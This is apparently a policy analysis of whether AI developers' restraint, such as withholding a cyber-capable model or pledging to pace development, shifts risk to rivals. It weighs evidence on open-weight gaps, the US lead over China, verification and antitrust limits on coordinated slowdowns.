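The evidence doesn't show that withholding the model was pointless. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a complex simulated attack on a company, but the simulated network had no active defences. General availability also need not mean unrestricted use, since a developer can make a public model refuse dangerous requests. The partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than 23 days. Software makers had already repaired the flaws described above.

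The case does not show much displacement either. OpenAI is very unlikely to have developed GPT-5.5 in response to a decision announced three weeks earlier, so it would presumably have released the model anyway. Estimating *d* would require knowing how many people used GPT-5.5 for risky work only because they could not buy Mythos Preview. Estimating *b* would require knowing how well OpenAI's safeguards stopped them.

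The case is much better evidence about the value of the time gained through restraint. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. According to The Decoder, AISI also thinks that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A rival may therefore match a withheld hacking tool without trying to build one.

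Models that anyone can download are a more serious concern, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best such model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would arrive in October or November 2026.

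In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his earlier views on open models after "Black October", a month with a surge in disclosures of critical security flaws. His best guess is that people were working faster behind the scenes to patch the internet. A disclosure may mean that a defender found the flaw first, so a rise in disclosures is poor evidence that attackers are winning. It also doesn't show which models anyone used.

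Anthropic also changed how it limited access to its models. It had said from the start that it wanted to release similar models once it had better safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5 to the public and a more restricted version, Mythos 5. According to the unofficial website mythos.one, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals whose work needs fewer restrictions.

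This approach should cause less displacement than withholding a whole model. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet can stay with Anthropic. Only customers with dangerous requests, or legitimate requests that look dangerous, have a reason to leave. In the test above, *q* is smaller and consists mostly of requests that are riskiest to accept.

Government restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI then kept customers from avoiding limits by switching between the two companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes the government's restrictions as having few rules and little transparency,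 which makes them a poor model for regulation, but they show how a common limit can prevent risk from shifting to a competitor.

### Did customers leave after the September pledges?

Slower progress could also drive away ordinary customers. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the September pledges worried some startups that build products on these developers' models. This concern doesn't show how many customers moved.

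Start-ups had little reason to switch models at once, because a pledge to slow down does not make existing models worse and a start-up gains nothing by leaving until a rival offers something better. The leaders of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had also endorsed pacing, so it was unclear which major American competitor would continue at full speed.

A start-up is more likely to hedge. It can build its product to work with models from two developers, then send most of its requests to whichever is better that month. This shifts little activity at first, but it makes later switching cheap. Suppose switching developers used to cost a start-up $200,000 in engineering work and now costs $10,000. A small advantage may then be enough for it to switch to a rival, and *d* will be higher the next time a careful developer delays a model.

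A fair measurement would compare changes in how customers divide their spending after a developer's delay with changes among similar customers whose developer did not delay. Total revenue is a poor substitute because a developer in a fast-growing market can lose many requests to rivals and still report a record quarter. Lost business can also have causes other than delay. Anthropic lost a partner's work during its dispute with the Department of Defense because of fear of the government rather than slower progress.

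### How much time does the lead over China allow?

Even if American developers agreed to slow down together, foreign competitors could still overtake them. Amodei argues that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that US companies have over authoritarian countries, mainly China. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that if the US slows by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead and create a significant national security risk.

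How restrictive this limit is depends on whether developers slow down or stop. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and continue at their present speed. If American developers stop completely, their lead is gone in six months. If they continue at half speed, it lasts a year, and at 80% of full speed it lasts two and a half years. A six-week pause would use up nearly a quarter of the lead.

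Barry's figure of six to seven months is the most specific evidence for such a lead, but it compares closed models with open-weight ones and covers only hacking. A Chinese company might have a better model that it has not released, or might be further behind in other fields. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap, which would shorten all these periods. The periods would be longer if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, because slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

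The China argument also depends on a Chinese lead being especially dangerous. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most capable AI is built will shape the norms for its use, and that authoritarian governments could use it for repression and military advantage. In the test, *b* would then include this political harm as well as the risk of accidents. If *a* is 1% and the political harm raises *b* to the equivalent of 10%, restraint backfires once rivals take more than a tenth of the activity. The result then depends heavily on the size of the political harm, which nobody knows how to measure.

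In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities count as a lead, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the US will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors.

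A lead over competitors is valuable only if the developer can control what it has built, and the purpose of slowing down is to improve that control. A developer that gives up three months of a six-month lead to fix a dangerous model may therefore be protecting the lead's value. This doesn't justify unlimited delay, but losing part of a lead doesn't necessarily reduce security.

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Since then, Amodei has welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give each country some idea of whether the other has problems serious enough to make slowing down attractive, though it would not itself slow either one.

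### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the problem of checking

If one company's restraint shifts risk to less cautious competitors, the obvious remedy is for rivals to slow down together. The employees of frontier AI companies who wrote to the US government in July 2026 wanted the tools to make this possible. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

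The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists unusually senior signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

The signatories agreed on less than the list suggests. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because planning is better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies see the same problem, but only weak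 evidence that they would accept the same solution.

Any solution would need a way to check that rivals had slowed down. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, a 2026 analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, explains why this is harder than counting nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can't easily detect a better algorithm. Some work also takes place on classified networks, and in May the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on them.

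Amodei's plan would have embedded evaluators check on companies, but they could check only the companies that admit them, which are probably the ones that least need watching. Nolan reports that developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The race models seem to conflict on whether such openness is wise. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. The findings differ largely because the firms can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take less care. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond over time, so each can punish a rival that speeds up. This suggests having evaluators publish whether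 a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but not exactly how capable its unreleased models are.

Fudan University is sceptical of Anthropic's motives. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a verified, collective slowdown. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days earlier, and it released two powerful models on 9 June. The releases did not contradict its proposal, because Anthropic had said that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one. But they made the proposal less persuasive to anyone waiting for someone else to slow down first.

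### Antitrust law and an exemption

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break the law. US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly could have the same effect, whatever its purpose.

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed pacing. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The four statements seem to be weak evidence of such an agreement. Each company may decide for itself to slow down, even if it knows that rivals are doing the same, and none of the statements set a common date or limit. A signed agreement on how fast to improve models would be much riskier legally.

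Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right. Two companies would probably need a waiver to agree to postpone their next models for three months, but they may not need one to warn each other about a security flaw, because the warning doesn't limit what they sell.

The objection to an antitrust exemption is that executives who may lawfully discuss when to release their models could easily move on to discussing what to charge for them. Even the cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model has this problem, because each firm holds back only as long as its rival does, and companies can keep prices high in the same way. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

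Antitrust guidance would help with evaluators, incident reports and shared tests. It probably would not make it legally safe for companies to agree on a speed limit, since private plaintiffs can sue even when a regulator has no objection. A law that set the limit for everyone would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. It would also deal with displacement to American rivals, since none of them could lawfully take up the activity.

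### Can a developer afford to act alone?

The developers' own accounts, however, suggest that solitary restraint is not ruinous. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and lead but gives no amounts, so it is hard to judge how large the sacrifice was. Still, the company was ahead of its competitors in September, as Karpf noted, five months after it withheld Mythos Preview.

OpenAI has described what it gives up through restraint mostly as time and computing power, including the training pauses and the monitoring that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That may deny existing investors an early chance to sell, but it doesn't by itself slow the development of any model, and a company can have other reasons to postpone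 a share offering.

These examples show that a leading developer can survive limited restraint, but not that it could survive a year without a new model, or that a company in fourth place could withstand the same delay as one in first. A leader can give up part of its lead for safety and still be ahead, whereas a developer that is already behind starts losing customers as soon as it delays.

Whether a developer can afford restraint is also a separate question from whether the work it declines goes to rivals. A careless rival can take half of the requests a developer declines while the developer remains very profitable, which makes the restraint affordable but harmful. A developer can also lose a great deal of money on a delay that nobody else exploits. Developers could help outsiders distinguish these effects by publishing what happens to the business they turn away. If Anthropic disclosed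 how many customers had asked for Mythos Preview in April and how many of them later bought a rival's model for the same work, outsiders could begin to estimate *d*.
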